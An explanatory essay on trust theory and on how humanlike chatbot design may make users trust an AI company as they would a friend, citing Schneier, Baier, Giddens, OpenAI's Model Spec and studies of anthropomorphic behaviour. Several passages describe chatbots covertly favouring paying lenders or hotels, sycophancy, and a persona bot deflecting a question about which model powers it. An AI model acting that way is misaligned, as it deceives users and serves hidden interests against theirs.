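# How humanlike AI design leads people to trust a company's service as they would a friend

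## How does trusting a person differ from trusting an institution?

Companies run the most widely used chatbots as services. Unlike a bank's website, a chatbot converses in ordinary language, and many chatbots also have a name, a memory of past conversations and a warm manner. Users therefore deal with a company through something that resembles a person. The security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted in *AI and Trust* (2023) that people would mistake such services for friends. To judge that prediction, we need some idea of what trust in a friend is and how it differs from trust in a company. Philosophers, sociologists and management researchers worked out most of this long before chatbots existed.

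*Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human, such as believing that a car is in a bad mood. *Humanlike design* refers to a maker's choices that invite anthropomorphism, such as a name, a voice, warmth or follow-up questions. The *persona* is the consistent character a chatbot presents to its users. The *provider* is the company that runs the chatbot and decides how it behaves and what happens to the data.

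### What trust is

People need trust only when they have something to lose. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting them to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Someone who leaves a house key with a neighbour so she can feed the cat accepts that she could go through the drawers, but expects her not to.

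Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from both predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, so nobody brings him any. An employee can cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager removes most of the risk by threatening to punish any trick the colleague tries. Laws and inspectors protect a bank's customers in roughly the same way, so it's fair to ask whether those customers "trust" the bank at all.

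Willingness to be vulnerable depends partly on temperament, since some people trust more readily than others, and partly on what the truster makes of the other party. Earlier researchers had listed up to ten characteristics that make someone seem trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three judgements:

- Ability is competence in the matter at hand. It does not carry over from one matter to another: a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
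- Integrity means that the other party keeps to principles which the truster finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough. A firm that holds faithfully to the principle of profit at any cost is consistent, but few of its customers would credit it with integrity.
- Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the truster good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive", out of some attachment to this truster in particular.

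Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee deciding whether to trust a possible mentor. If the mentor is highly able and known to be honest but has no special attachment to the junior, the junior might still not admit a serious mistake, because the mentor might use the information to help the company at the junior's expense. A mentor who cares about the junior but lacks ability poses another risk, because he may tell the wrong people. The researchers also propose that integrity matters most early on, when the truster can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two get to know each other.

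The model describes trust between two individuals at work. Other researchers have since studied trust in teams and whole organisations, and ability and integrity seem to apply there fairly well, since a bank can be competent and keep its word. Benevolence is harder to apply because its definition excludes the profit motive. A company can employ kind people, but it is not obvious what would make a profit-making company itself benevolent.

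### A parcel, carried by a friend or by the post

Schneier explains the difference with a parcel that has to cross town. The sender can ask a friend to take it, or can pay the Post Office. Asking the friend is a case of *personal trust*: reliance on someone's character and goodwill towards you. Paying the Post Office is a case of *institutional trust*: reliance on an organisation because laws, contracts, audits and reputation make it predictable. (Schneier's own names for them are interpersonal trust and social trust.)

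Someone who gives a parcel to a friend to deliver expects it to arrive because they know the friend and have seen how she keeps her promises. If they send it through the Post Office instead, they know nothing about the person who will carry it, and do not need to. Airline passengers likewise cannot assess the pilot, so they rely on the airline to provide pilots who are well trained and rested. Schneier thinks a fast-food restaurant staffed by teenagers probably serves safer food than an expensive restaurant, because the chain's procedures govern nearly everything the teenagers do.

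Schneier argues that morals and concern for reputation keep people honest when they know each other, while laws and security technology do so between strangers. This division is a little too neat, because companies also guard their reputations, and Schneier himself names reputation, along with the law, as a limit on what corporations get away with. But he seems right that only trust based on laws and security technology can scale to a worldwide delivery network. A system that large has to run on rules, which makes it rigid and leaves little room for context. A courier who finds nobody at home follows a procedure, even where a friend dropping off the same package would use her judgement.

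If the friend opens the parcel and reads the letters inside, the sender will feel betrayed, and the harm to the friendship may matter more than anything in the letters. The sender can ask for an explanation, accept an apology, tell mutual acquaintances or stop seeing her, but hardly anyone would sue. If the delivery company loses the parcel, the sender is annoyed and uses the tracking number and the claim form, then perhaps goes to a regulator or a small-claims court. These remedies don't depend on anyone at the company feeling sorry.

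Confusing the two kinds of trust can leave people worse off. Someone who thought of a delivery company as a friend might not bother with the receipt or insurance for a parcel. If the parcel were then lost, they would have no claim as a customer, and they couldn't count on the company's loyalty as they could a friend's.

### Betrayal and disappointment

The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) suggests why a person's failure can feel like betrayal, while an institution's feels like bad service. Baier defines trust as reliance on another person's goodwill towards you. People also rely on each other's habits, fear or self-interest, but she does not count this as trust. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, because he had never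 kept his hours for their sake.

People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier points out that after a poisoning scare at the local shop, customers may have no choice but to go on buying food there. They no longer trust the people around them, but they can count on the new security guards to frighten off a poisoner. Customers rely on the shopkeeper's interest in profits to make him careful, and they may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while that wish costs him nothing. Many dealings with businesses probably combine reliance and trust in this way, which helps to explain why customers sometimes feel betrayed by a company and not merely badly served.

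Baier adds that people trust someone *with* something they care about, and give that person some discretion over how to look after it. The limits of that discretion mostly go unspoken. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if he meant well. Someone who confides in a friend trusts her to listen and keep the matter private, and does not expect her to fix the problem. Between friends, most people pick up such limits from cues. An institution has to write them down in a contract or privacy policy, and a customer who never reads it may assume the institution observes the same limits a friend would.

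Much institutional trust is only reliance by Baier's test. Schneier comes close to agreeing when he describes confidence in an airline or a bank as "no more than reliability and predictability". Mayer and colleagues would presumably also doubt that it is trust when outside controls are all that make an institution reliable. The word is still worth keeping for institutions because the customer remains at risk. A depositor cannot inspect the bank's books, and the inspectors who can are strangers whom she cannot watch either.

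### Trust from evidence and trust from feeling

Trust is a feeling as well as a judgement that can be well or badly founded. In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier observed that trust has its own "special feel", which people notice most when they walk from a safe neighbourhood into a tense one.

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, tried to measure two kinds of trust separately. He asked 194 managers and professionals to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with eleven statements about a particular colleague. Six were about what he called cognition-based trust, which rests on evidence of reliability, such as having a good track record or not making the respondent's job harder through careless work. The other five were about affect-based trust, which rests on an emotional bond. For these, respondents rated whether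 the two could freely share feelings and hopes, whether the colleague would respond caringly to a problem, and whether both would feel a loss if one of them had to transfer.

In McAllister's theory, the two kinds of trust have different sources. Cognition-based trust should grow from professional credentials and a record of doing the job well. Affect-based trust should grow from frequent contact and from unrewarded help that goes beyond the job, because an onlooker cannot easily attribute such help to self-interest. Affect-based trust normally requires some evidence of reliability first, but McAllister suggests that it can later last without that evidence. Once people believe that a colleague genuinely cares about them, they stop questioning that belief, and "transgressions are discounted in advance or explained away".

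If that is right, trust based on feeling is the kind that can last after the evidence stops supporting it. However, McAllister took this idea from earlier research on close relationships and did not test it himself. He says his study did not examine whether feeling can lead to belief in someone's reliability as well as result from it.

The measurements have problems too. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, reviewed 184 studies that used the distinction. They cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.76, meaning that people who score high on one scale usually score high on the other. They consider the affect-based scale the weaker one. On their reading, most of its statements are about what someone believes about a relationship and hardly touch on emotion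 or mood. Other researchers have noted that the scale closely resembles benevolence in the model of Mayer and colleagues, where ability and integrity correspond to evidence-based trust. People can surely trust from evidence or from feeling, but a questionnaire result that shows a rise in only one deserves some suspicion.

### Where people meet the system

In *Trust and Power* (2017), whose part on trust first appeared in German in 1968, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguishes personal trust from *system trust*. He treats trust as a way of coping with a future that holds far more possibilities than anyone can plan for, since trusting lets people set most of those possibilities aside and act. Personal trust grows out of familiarity with someone, while people can place system trust in money, for example, without knowing any of the people who keep its value steady. System trust is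 his term for institutional trust, though his systems are broader than single organisations.

In a later essay he drew a further line, between trust and confidence. As Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, has it, people who do not consider any alternative are in a state of confidence. They accept banknotes, and they walk down the street without expecting a car to leave the road and hit them. People who see a risk and choose to take it are trusting, as when they buy a used car or leave a child with a new babysitter. The difference comes out when things go badly. Those who had confidence blame something outside themselves, while those who trusted have to consider their own part, and may regret the choice. (Baier's betrayed friend looks outward, at the friend. Most people who have been let down will recognise both reactions.)

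Luhmann thinks that taking part in the economy or in politics requires confidence rather than trust, because nobody can really opt out. But confidence isn't limited to institutions, nor trust to people. A patient may see a visit to the doctor as unavoidable, which makes it a matter of confidence in medicine, or as a risky choice, which makes it a matter of trust. People can also have one attitude without the other. Those who have a low opinion of bureaucracy or big corporations may still trust their own bank or doctor after good experiences with them.

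In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens calls large impersonal arrangements such as medicine, aviation and money "abstract systems". He calls the points where ordinary people meet their representatives, such as judges, doctors and flight attendants, "access points". Giddens writes that everyone involved knows that safety in the air depends on the whole aviation system, yet the crew's "studied casualness and calm cheer" probably reassures passengers as much as any number of safety statistics would. The staff also keep a good deal out of sight. Patients would not trust a hospital so easily if they knew about every mistake on its wards.

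Giddens argues that trust in an abstract system gives people security but very little else. It lacks the mutuality and intimacy of trust in a person, and when the system fails, it "answers back" only in statistics. In modern life, two people have to work at personal trust, and they win it through warmth and by opening up to each other. The staff people meet at a system's access points link the two kinds of trust, so they take great pains to appear trustworthy. Giddens treats religion as an exception. Its figures are personal, so believers can trust them as they would a person.

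Giddens says that contact at an access point can become something close to friendship, as with a doctor, dentist or travel agent whom someone has dealt with for years. A patient who trusts her doctor in this way isn't necessarily mistaken, because the doctor is a person who can come to care about her and is bound by a code of professional ethics as well as the hospital's rules.

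## Why might a chatbot lead people to trust a company as they would a friend?

Schneier predicts that people will treat a chatbot as a friend even though, unlike a doctor who becomes a patient's friend, it is only a company's software. He calls this a category error, a philosopher's term for treating something as the wrong kind of thing. In 2025 he restated the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, with a few important changes.

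### Schneier's argument

Schneier first argues that people confuse trusting a friend with trusting an airline because English uses the same word for both. English speakers also use the same grammar for companies as for people, and Schneier notices himself doing this when he writes that corporations "like" the confusion. The point about language seems the weakest part of his argument, because people also use one word for loving their children and loving ice cream, and they rarely confuse the two. A shared word may make a confusion harder to notice, but something else has to cause it.

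Conversation is a likelier cause. Schneier thinks people readily see whatever speaks their language as a person, and sometimes have trouble seeing speakers of other languages that way. Studies of babies who cannot yet talk give this some support. Researchers describe these studies on the blog of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics. To recognise an agent, meaning something that acts on its own purposes, babies often rely more on its ability to communicate than on its physical likeness to a person or animal. One possible reason is that communication only makes sense between agents, a link that may be too old in human evolution for people to override easily.

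Schneier adds that people assume a thing is the same on the inside as on the surface. This assumption works for other human beings, who are "people through and through", and for a tax office, which looks like the bureaucracy it is. It is less reliable for companies, because customers sometimes mistake the organisation for its spokesperson. He thinks the difference between surface and inside is greatest with AI. A chatbot talks like a person, but it is a system that a company has trained and given instructions its users can't see.

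Companies profit when customers think of them as friends, which is why they have mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier believes that AI companies choose humanlike interfaces for the same reason, and that they could instead build something "more obviously a service", like a search engine. The likeness is only partly a choice, because a language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing and would sound somewhat human even if nobody at the company wanted it to. But companies decide what to do with that tendency. *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (Peter, West and Riemer, 2025) points out that OpenAI was working on letting users give its chatbot ChatGPT a "personality", and that ChatGPT often asks follow-up questions to keep the conversation going. Choosing a humanlike design does not by itself prove that a company wants people to mistake its service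 for a friend, since many people may find conversation the easiest way to use a computer.

The last step of the 2023 essay's argument is about power. People may have little choice but to depend on AI companies, much as they depend on the local police, and Schneier expects them to forget this because they will be "fixated on the person we think the AI is". The 2025 version omits this claim about forgetting, along with the passages on the inside and the surface and on humanlike design as a choice. It treats power as a separate concern, because people will often have to entrust themselves to AI whether or not they mistake it for something else. People who depend on AI because they have no alternative haven't made an error, so correcting their idea of what a chatbot is would not help them.

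Mistaking a company for a friend can harm users because companies have interests of their own. Schneier calls many internet services "double agents". People use a search engine as if it served only them, while other companies pay to appear at the top of the results. A chatbot may recommend a hotel because it suits the user best or because the hotel paid the provider, and the user has no list of results to compare it with. Schneier expects personal assistants to make this worse, since they work better the more they know about their users. In 2025, he added that hackers may also manipulate the answers, so even an honest provider's chatbot could serve someone else.

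### Three claims in one

Schneier is making a prediction, and he reports no experiments. To test it, we need to separate three claims that he runs together.

- *Misplaced expectations* means that users expect from a service what only a friend owes them, such as keeping a secret or putting their interests first. If this happens, people should check the terms of a warm, chatty service less often than those of a plain one. They should also feel betrayed, and not just annoyed, when they find out that the company used what they told it.
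- *Split trust* means that users trust the persona even while they distrust the provider. In that case, people who would never fill in a company's questionnaire about their marriage will tell its chatbot. A scandal at the company will lower their opinion of the company but hardly change how they use the chatbot.
- *Trust transfer* means that trust in the persona raises trust in the provider. Then a warmer chatbot should improve people's opinion of the company, and a bad experience with the chatbot should damage it.

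Schneier's essay gives some support to each of these explanations. People who think of companies as friends have misplaced expectations. Users who are so taken with a persona that they forget the corporation behind it show something close to split trust, though forgetting a company is not quite the same as distrusting it. A customer who mistakes an organisation for its pleasant spokesperson is transferring trust from the spokesperson to the organisation.

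If users judged a chatbot and its company entirely separately, trust could not transfer from one to the other. But weaker forms of split trust and trust transfer can occur together. Someone may trust a chatbot far more than its maker and still think a little better of the maker than before, so a survey that finds a gap between the two ratings does not rule out transfer. Finding that people who trust the chatbot also trust the company does not establish transfer either, because they may have liked the company first. To test for transfer, researchers have to change the chatbot's persona and see whether opinions of the company change too.

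A company doesn't need all three to be true. It receives whatever users type whether they like the company or not, so split trust may benefit it about as much as transfer would. Users with split trust would sincerely say they don't trust the company while giving it information they would otherwise share only with a friend.

### Asking for advice on a loan

Suppose a woman needs to borrow $10,000 from a lender that charges 1% interest a month, and she wants advice on whether to repay it over three years or five. Over three years, she would pay $332 a month and about $1,960 in total interest. Over five years, she would pay $222 a month but about $3,350 in interest.

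She could ask a friend. He may know little about interest rates and get the sums wrong. But he knows that she might lose her job and that she hates owing money, he gains nothing from either answer, and he will have to face her if his advice turns out badly. If he is wrong, she can expect an apology and probably nothing else.

A client can rely on a regulated financial adviser who may not care about her at all, because the adviser is trained and bound by professional rules and the law, and she can complain if the advice breaks those rules. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) calls this confidence, using the word more narrowly than Luhmann does and in a sense close to institutional trust. How much it protects her depends on what the rules require. In *AI and the scaling of betrayal*, a discussion of Schneier's essay on the forum Hacker News,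 someone who works in insurance contrasts two kinds of seller, who may be equally pleasant to deal with: a captive agent, who works for the insurer, and an independent broker, who often has something close to a legal duty of loyalty to the client.

If she asks a chatbot, it can do the sums in a second. If it has a memory, it may also bring up the shaky job and ask how she is coping. She gets something like the adviser's competence in the friend's manner, but possibly without the friend's goodwill or the adviser's professional duties. She does have the provider's testing, its wish to keep her as a customer, its terms of service and whatever general consumer law applies.

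Now suppose that the lender pays the provider for referrals, and pays more for five-year loans. The chatbot could truthfully stress that $222 a month is safer for someone who might lose her job. A good friend might say the same, so she cannot tell from the answer whether the payment influenced it. Manzini and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user trusts an assistant as she would a friend to book holidays that suit her, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

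If the woman has misplaced expectations, she assumes that the chatbot would have mentioned any payment. If her trust is split, she follows the recommendation in conversation but would throw away a letter from the provider recommending the same lender. If trust transfers, she becomes more willing to open an account should the provider ever start a bank.

A user might also mistake the chatbot for a professional adviser rather than a friend. Manzini and colleagues suggest that someone who asks an assistant for medical advice may expect it to be committed to their health, because doctors' professional duties lead patients to expect that of doctors. Schneier's contrast between friends and services doesn't cover this mistake, which may be common where money or health is at stake. The chatbot doesn't need to be very warm to cause it, and a confident, expert tone would probably be enough.

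### Mascots, clerks and car dealers

Companies used friendly salespeople long before chatbots existed. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay thinks the supposed threat just sounds like salespeople. The reader says their financial adviser is friendly and knows all about their finances but still tries to sell them junk products, and their nice travel agent picks hotels that pay large kickbacks.

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, recommend thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose goals the company sets. They report that research on selling has found that empathy, active listening and adaptability help to build trust, and chatbots imitate all three in conversation. Unlike a human salesperson, they argue, a chatbot has no moral accountability. A bank clerk whose manager tells her to push bad loans on pensioners can feel ashamed, refuse, resign or talk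 to a journalist, and so can the other staff at Giddens's access points. Mascots can't do any of this either, but hardly anyone confides in them about personal matters such as debt.

The objection still has some force, because people have had generations to learn about salespeople. A car buyer knows who pays the salesperson and trusts his advice less as a result. If users come to see chatbots in the same way, the problem Schneier describes will shrink. But a salesperson's job is obvious in a showroom, while the same chatbot may help someone with homework, listen to their troubles and later suggest a loan. Peter and colleagues ask what could sell better than "a trusted companion casually recommending a product".

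Schneier notes that borrowers once needed a personal relationship with a banker, but now deal with algorithms and have many more options. Another reader replied that people rejected by the algorithm have nobody to appeal to. A chatbot could let borrowers talk through their case again, but it might not be able to make exceptions as a banker could.

### Does trust come in kinds?

One participant in the Hacker News discussion rejects the distinction between kinds of trust. This person writes that trust is "infinitely grey" and only describes how confident people are that the future will match their expectations. Friends lose money, card machines fail and AI systems order the wrong product. On this view, people can't make a category error about trust because it has no categories. Someone else replied that it can still be useful to discuss different areas of a spectrum.

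People can be equally confident for different reasons. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) retells the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears the law. The women may be as sure of fair treatment as the staff of a decent employer, but only they would have new reason to worry if the government repealed the law. Similarly, a borrower might be 90% sure that her friend will give her good advice and 90% sure that a chatbot will. If she learned that a lender had started paying the chatbot's provider, only her opinion of the chatbot should change.

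The critic has a point, because most relationships mix the two kinds of trust, and Ryan treats the components of trust as matters of degree. The mistake people make is probably less clear-cut than "category error" suggests. They may be relying on the wrong evidence, since warmth is decent evidence of a friend's intentions but not of a company's.

### Can anyone trust an AI system?

Ryan thinks that people can rely on an AI system but can never trust it. He was writing before today's chatbots, about AI built for specific tasks. He was arguing against the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had proposed that people should trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. *Keep Trusting*, a defence of the guiding idea of trustworthy AI, reports that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called that idea "conceptual nonsense".

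Ryan draws five components of trust from the philosophical literature. The truster has confidence that the other party will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. The truster may also feel betrayed by a failure, and expects the other party to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan agrees that people can have confidence in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to it. But it has no feelings, so it can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and nobody can hold it responsible. When a computer won't start, its owner is disappointed but not betrayed. Some theories define trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do, and by that definition people could trust AI, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust.

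Ryan applies this to another philosopher's story about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. The owner needs to get his wife to hospital, but the robot will not drive through a red light, and the owner feels let down. Ryan thinks this shows only that the owner had misplaced his trust.

Ryan worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from companies. He argues that users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its employees to protect them from scams. This is compatible with most of what Schneier says, because Ryan's argument is about whether an AI system can deserve trust, and people can trust something that doesn't deserve it.

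Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, agree that an assistant has no motives and cannot truly betray anyone, but they still want to keep the word "trust". One reason is that people who know they are dealing with a machine can still experience the relationship as one of trust, and ignoring this may mean overlooking how vulnerable they are. Another is that "reliance" suits things that behave regularly, whereas AI systems are often hard to predict, so users face the kind of uncertainty that trust involves. The argument from uncertainty is not very convincing, because farmers face uncertainty about the weather and do not trust it. The argument from experience is better, though Ryan could answer that these people are experiencing misplaced trust.

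Manzini and colleagues argue that trust in an assistant is justified when both the assistant and its developer are competent and aligned, meaning that they fit the user's values and interests. An assistant might calculate a loan correctly but still favour the lender, and a well-meaning developer might build something unreliable. They therefore want users to have evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and the outside bodies that oversee them. They accept that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. The remaining trust looks much like institutional trust, so they and Ryan may disagree less than it seems. Both views imply that people deciding whether to trust a chatbot should look closely at the company rather than rely on the chatbot's warm manner.

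*Caveat usor* (2023) takes a middle position that may fit chatbots better than either. It treats trust as a cluster of attitudes, only some of which require motives or feelings in the other party. One that does not is an unquestioning attitude, in which people stop asking whether a person or thing is doing its job. The woman with the loan can take this attitude to a chatbot without believing that it cares about her.

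### Users who know it is a machine

Peter and colleagues' article summarises their paper, *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025), which raises a harder problem for the idea of a category error. The research they review on the language models behind chatbots suggests that recent models often write more persuasively and empathetically than people, and that they can infer a user's traits from text and imitate human conversation convincingly, all without real empathy. Because these systems do display humanlike qualities when they communicate, Peter and colleagues expect that calls to stop anthropomorphising them "will fall flat".

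People may trust a chatbot as they would a friend without holding any false belief that someone could correct. *The Embodied Hijack*, which looks for the origin of such reactions in human evolution, cites a review of studies in which users attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none. A user could therefore know that she is talking to a company's software and still confide in it. Beliefs do make some difference, though. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found that AI surpassed human partners at establishing closeness only when the researchers labelled it as human.

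None of this research is directly about companies. A chatbot can converse well without being trusted, and users may enjoy talking to it without changing their opinion of the company that runs it.

Some users may also be playing along, as readers do when they grieve for a character in a novel. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) finds that the literature supports no general verdict for or against humanlike chatbots. Much depends on whether anyone discloses the potentially misleading design, whether it suits the setting, and whether users knowingly treat the chatbot "as if" it were human. Humanlike cues may also help, such as by making people more open to care. Manzini and colleagues allow that a friendly AI tutor could encourage a child to work at calculus, so long as the friendliness doesn't create false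 beliefs about the tutor. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, in *All Too Human?*, call the effects of humanlike AI often benign, but warn that people who form emotional connections to it may lose some privacy and autonomy. Playing along does not remove that risk, because a user who tells a chatbot about her debts is giving that information to a company even if she is only pretending that the chatbot is her friend.

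## How does design make a company's service seem like a person?

A chatbot has a character because its provider gave it one, in several stages. Some stages involve training the model, and others only require editing a page of text. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published documents describing the character they are aiming for.

### Building a persona

After its first training, a language model can continue almost any text, from a recipe to a contract, and has no settled character. The provider then trains it to play a part. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of a document on how its models should behave, explains that the company trains them further on texts formatted as conversations, in which the model plays only the "assistant".

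The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge possible answers to a message and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI planned to use the 2024 draft to guide the people who create this data. If raters prefer a friendly answer to an equally accurate curt one, the model will tend to become friendlier, even if nobody asks for warmth.

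Providers also try to give their models particular traits. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) counts tone, personality and the length of answers as part of a model's behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on a "constitution", a written set of principles. According to *SpecEval* (2025), the company says this gives them traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness.

The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes an assistant that earns trust by how it behaves. It shows empathy, makes principled decisions and is "always operating with people's best interests at heart". OpenAI has designed the assistant to show what Mayer and colleagues call integrity and benevolence. Some of the detailed rules, such as those against flattery and white lies, would serve users well. But benevolence in this sense excludes the profit motive, and OpenAI has to make money.

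In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also makes a promise in its own name, saying that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time that users spend without benefit. This is an institution's promise, and how far users can rely on it depends on whether outsiders can check it. The company also admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, partly because training can teach them things nobody intended.

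Even after training, a provider can change a chatbot's manner through the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, a model in ChatGPT, on 22 January 2026 to make its default personality more conversational. The notes also list a 10 February update that made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone", and a March update that cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in a newer model.

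Users can also adjust the persona. ChatGPT lets them choose a base style and tune its warmth and use of emoji. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as "decency", "vibrancy" and "subservience". Each slider had five positions, and the system added the current settings to the prompt with every message. Sixty people used the chatbot to talk through assigned situations. The same model, GPT-4.1, produced all the personalities, so changing the instructions was enough to turn a reserved assistant into an intense companion.

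Jayasiriwardene and colleagues also quote OpenAI, which said when it released GPT-5 that the model was meant to feel like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". This gives some support to Schneier's claim that AI companies want their services to come across as friends, though advertisers use the word "friend" loosely and OpenAI may only have meant a friendly expert.

Memory lets a persona seem to know the user. OpenAI lists memory as a feature of the product around the model, and a simple version needs only text. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant five facts about a user named Jordan and told it the facts came from earlier sessions. One was that Jordan works in payroll at a hospital in Columbus. An assistant with this note can ask Jordan how work is going, as a friend might.

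A voice adds cues that text lacks. In June 2025, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a voice with subtler intonation and more realistic pauses. The company called the voice more "human-like" and said it was better at expressing some emotions, including empathy and sarcasm.

A name can be the simplest way to make a service seem like a person. The October 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a bot called Fred, which another company has built on OpenAI's model GPT-4 without wanting users to know. A user asks whether GPT-4 powers the bot, and OpenAI considers "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" an acceptable answer. OpenAI adds that companies that use its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies. Even so, the user asked a fair question about who supplies the service, and the bot used its persona to avoid answering.

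### Which cues make a chatbot seem human?

In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) sort humanlike design features into cues of identity, language and behaviour. Identity cues include a face or a gender. Language cues include small talk, expressions of emotion and the word "I", and behavioural cues include emoticons, timing and gestures. Some cues are slight, such as a login box that shakes when someone types the wrong password, as if shaking its head.

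These cues don't always work, and people can also anthropomorphise without them, as when they see a sad face in a car's headlights. So a provider can make users more or less likely to see a person in its product, but it can't fully control whether they do. Díaz and colleagues, who work at Google, say the industry has no accepted standards for developing humanlike features or managing their hazards.

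Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how often chatbots give such cues in what they write. They drew up a list of 14 behaviours:

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, a personal history, personal relationships, words such as "I" and "we" |
| Claims to inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
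| Claims to a body | A physical form, movement, sensations |
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, relatability, explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user |

Validation means treating the user's feelings and opinions as legitimate, and relatability means expressing similar ones. A chatbot can do several of these things at once. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how the chatbot copes with awkward situations, and it replies that it understands how the user feels, that deep breaths have helped it, and that it sometimes steps outside for a few minutes.

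To collect enough conversations, the researchers had a language model play the user. They wrote 120 opening questions meant to draw out humanlike behaviour, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They then adapted each one to eight situations, from planning a trip to coping with burnout. This gave 960 conversations for each chatbot, with five replies in each. Three other language models judged each reply, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. (Pronouns only needed counting.)

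The four chatbots, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most common category of humanlike behaviour, followed by first-person pronouns. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. Humanlike behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that companies train their models to be friendly but to avoid claiming a family or a childhood. If they are right, a chatbot would seldom pretend to be human, and users could know what it is even though it constantly acts like a friend.

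For nine of the 14 humanlike behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second reply or later. A reply was also more likely to include humanlike behaviour if the previous one had. The researchers suggest that such behaviours may set a pattern for the conversation, but the topic could also explain the repetition, since a user who asks about childhood once may keep asking about it.

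The opening questions invited such behaviour, so these figures do not show how often people meet it in ordinary use. The models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them several times. But the ranking of the categories seems fairly robust, because it stayed the same when the researchers used other models to play the user and when they made the user sceptical or needy.

The researchers then tested whether these behaviours affect real people. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to chat for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, participants rated the first version 4 on average and the second 3.25. They also wrote a short description of the chatbot, and a program estimated whether their wording suited a human or a thing. The estimates favoured a human in both groups, by about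 four to one for the first version and three to one for the second.

The instructions a company writes can change how human its chatbot seems, and even a restrained chatbot seems fairly human. The two versions differed in many ways at once, so the experiment can't show which behaviours mattered most. It also measured how human the chatbots seemed, not whether people trusted them.

Yan and colleagues studied the user's side of more than 20,000 exchanges between language models. About 34% of the simulated users' messages treated the assistant as having a mind, often by asking for its opinion. Making the assistant sycophantic did not change this share, although it led the assistant to present itself as having a mind far more often. Memory changed the share with only some of the models playing the user. The simulated user's character often mattered more. The share was 13 percentage points higher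 for simulated users whose instructions described anxiety about close relationships.

Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones. The effect of that anxiety ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model played the user, and the researchers present their results as hypotheses to test with people. Their finding on sycophancy also seems at odds with the 1,101-person experiment, in which the chatbot's instructions clearly mattered, but the two studies measured different things. People can find a chatbot humanlike without saying anything to it that implies it has a mind.

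Companies and journalists can also influence users before a conversation begins by how they describe a model. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) compared videos that presented large language models as machines, tools or companions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites several studies in which calling a model a "collaborator" or a "tool" changed how people judged and used it, even when it behaved identically.

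### Are people polite to computers?

The best-known explanation for why people respond socially to software dates from the early 1990s, when Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed that *computers are social actors*. They meant that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In their view, human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so anything that gives social cues sets off the same reactions.

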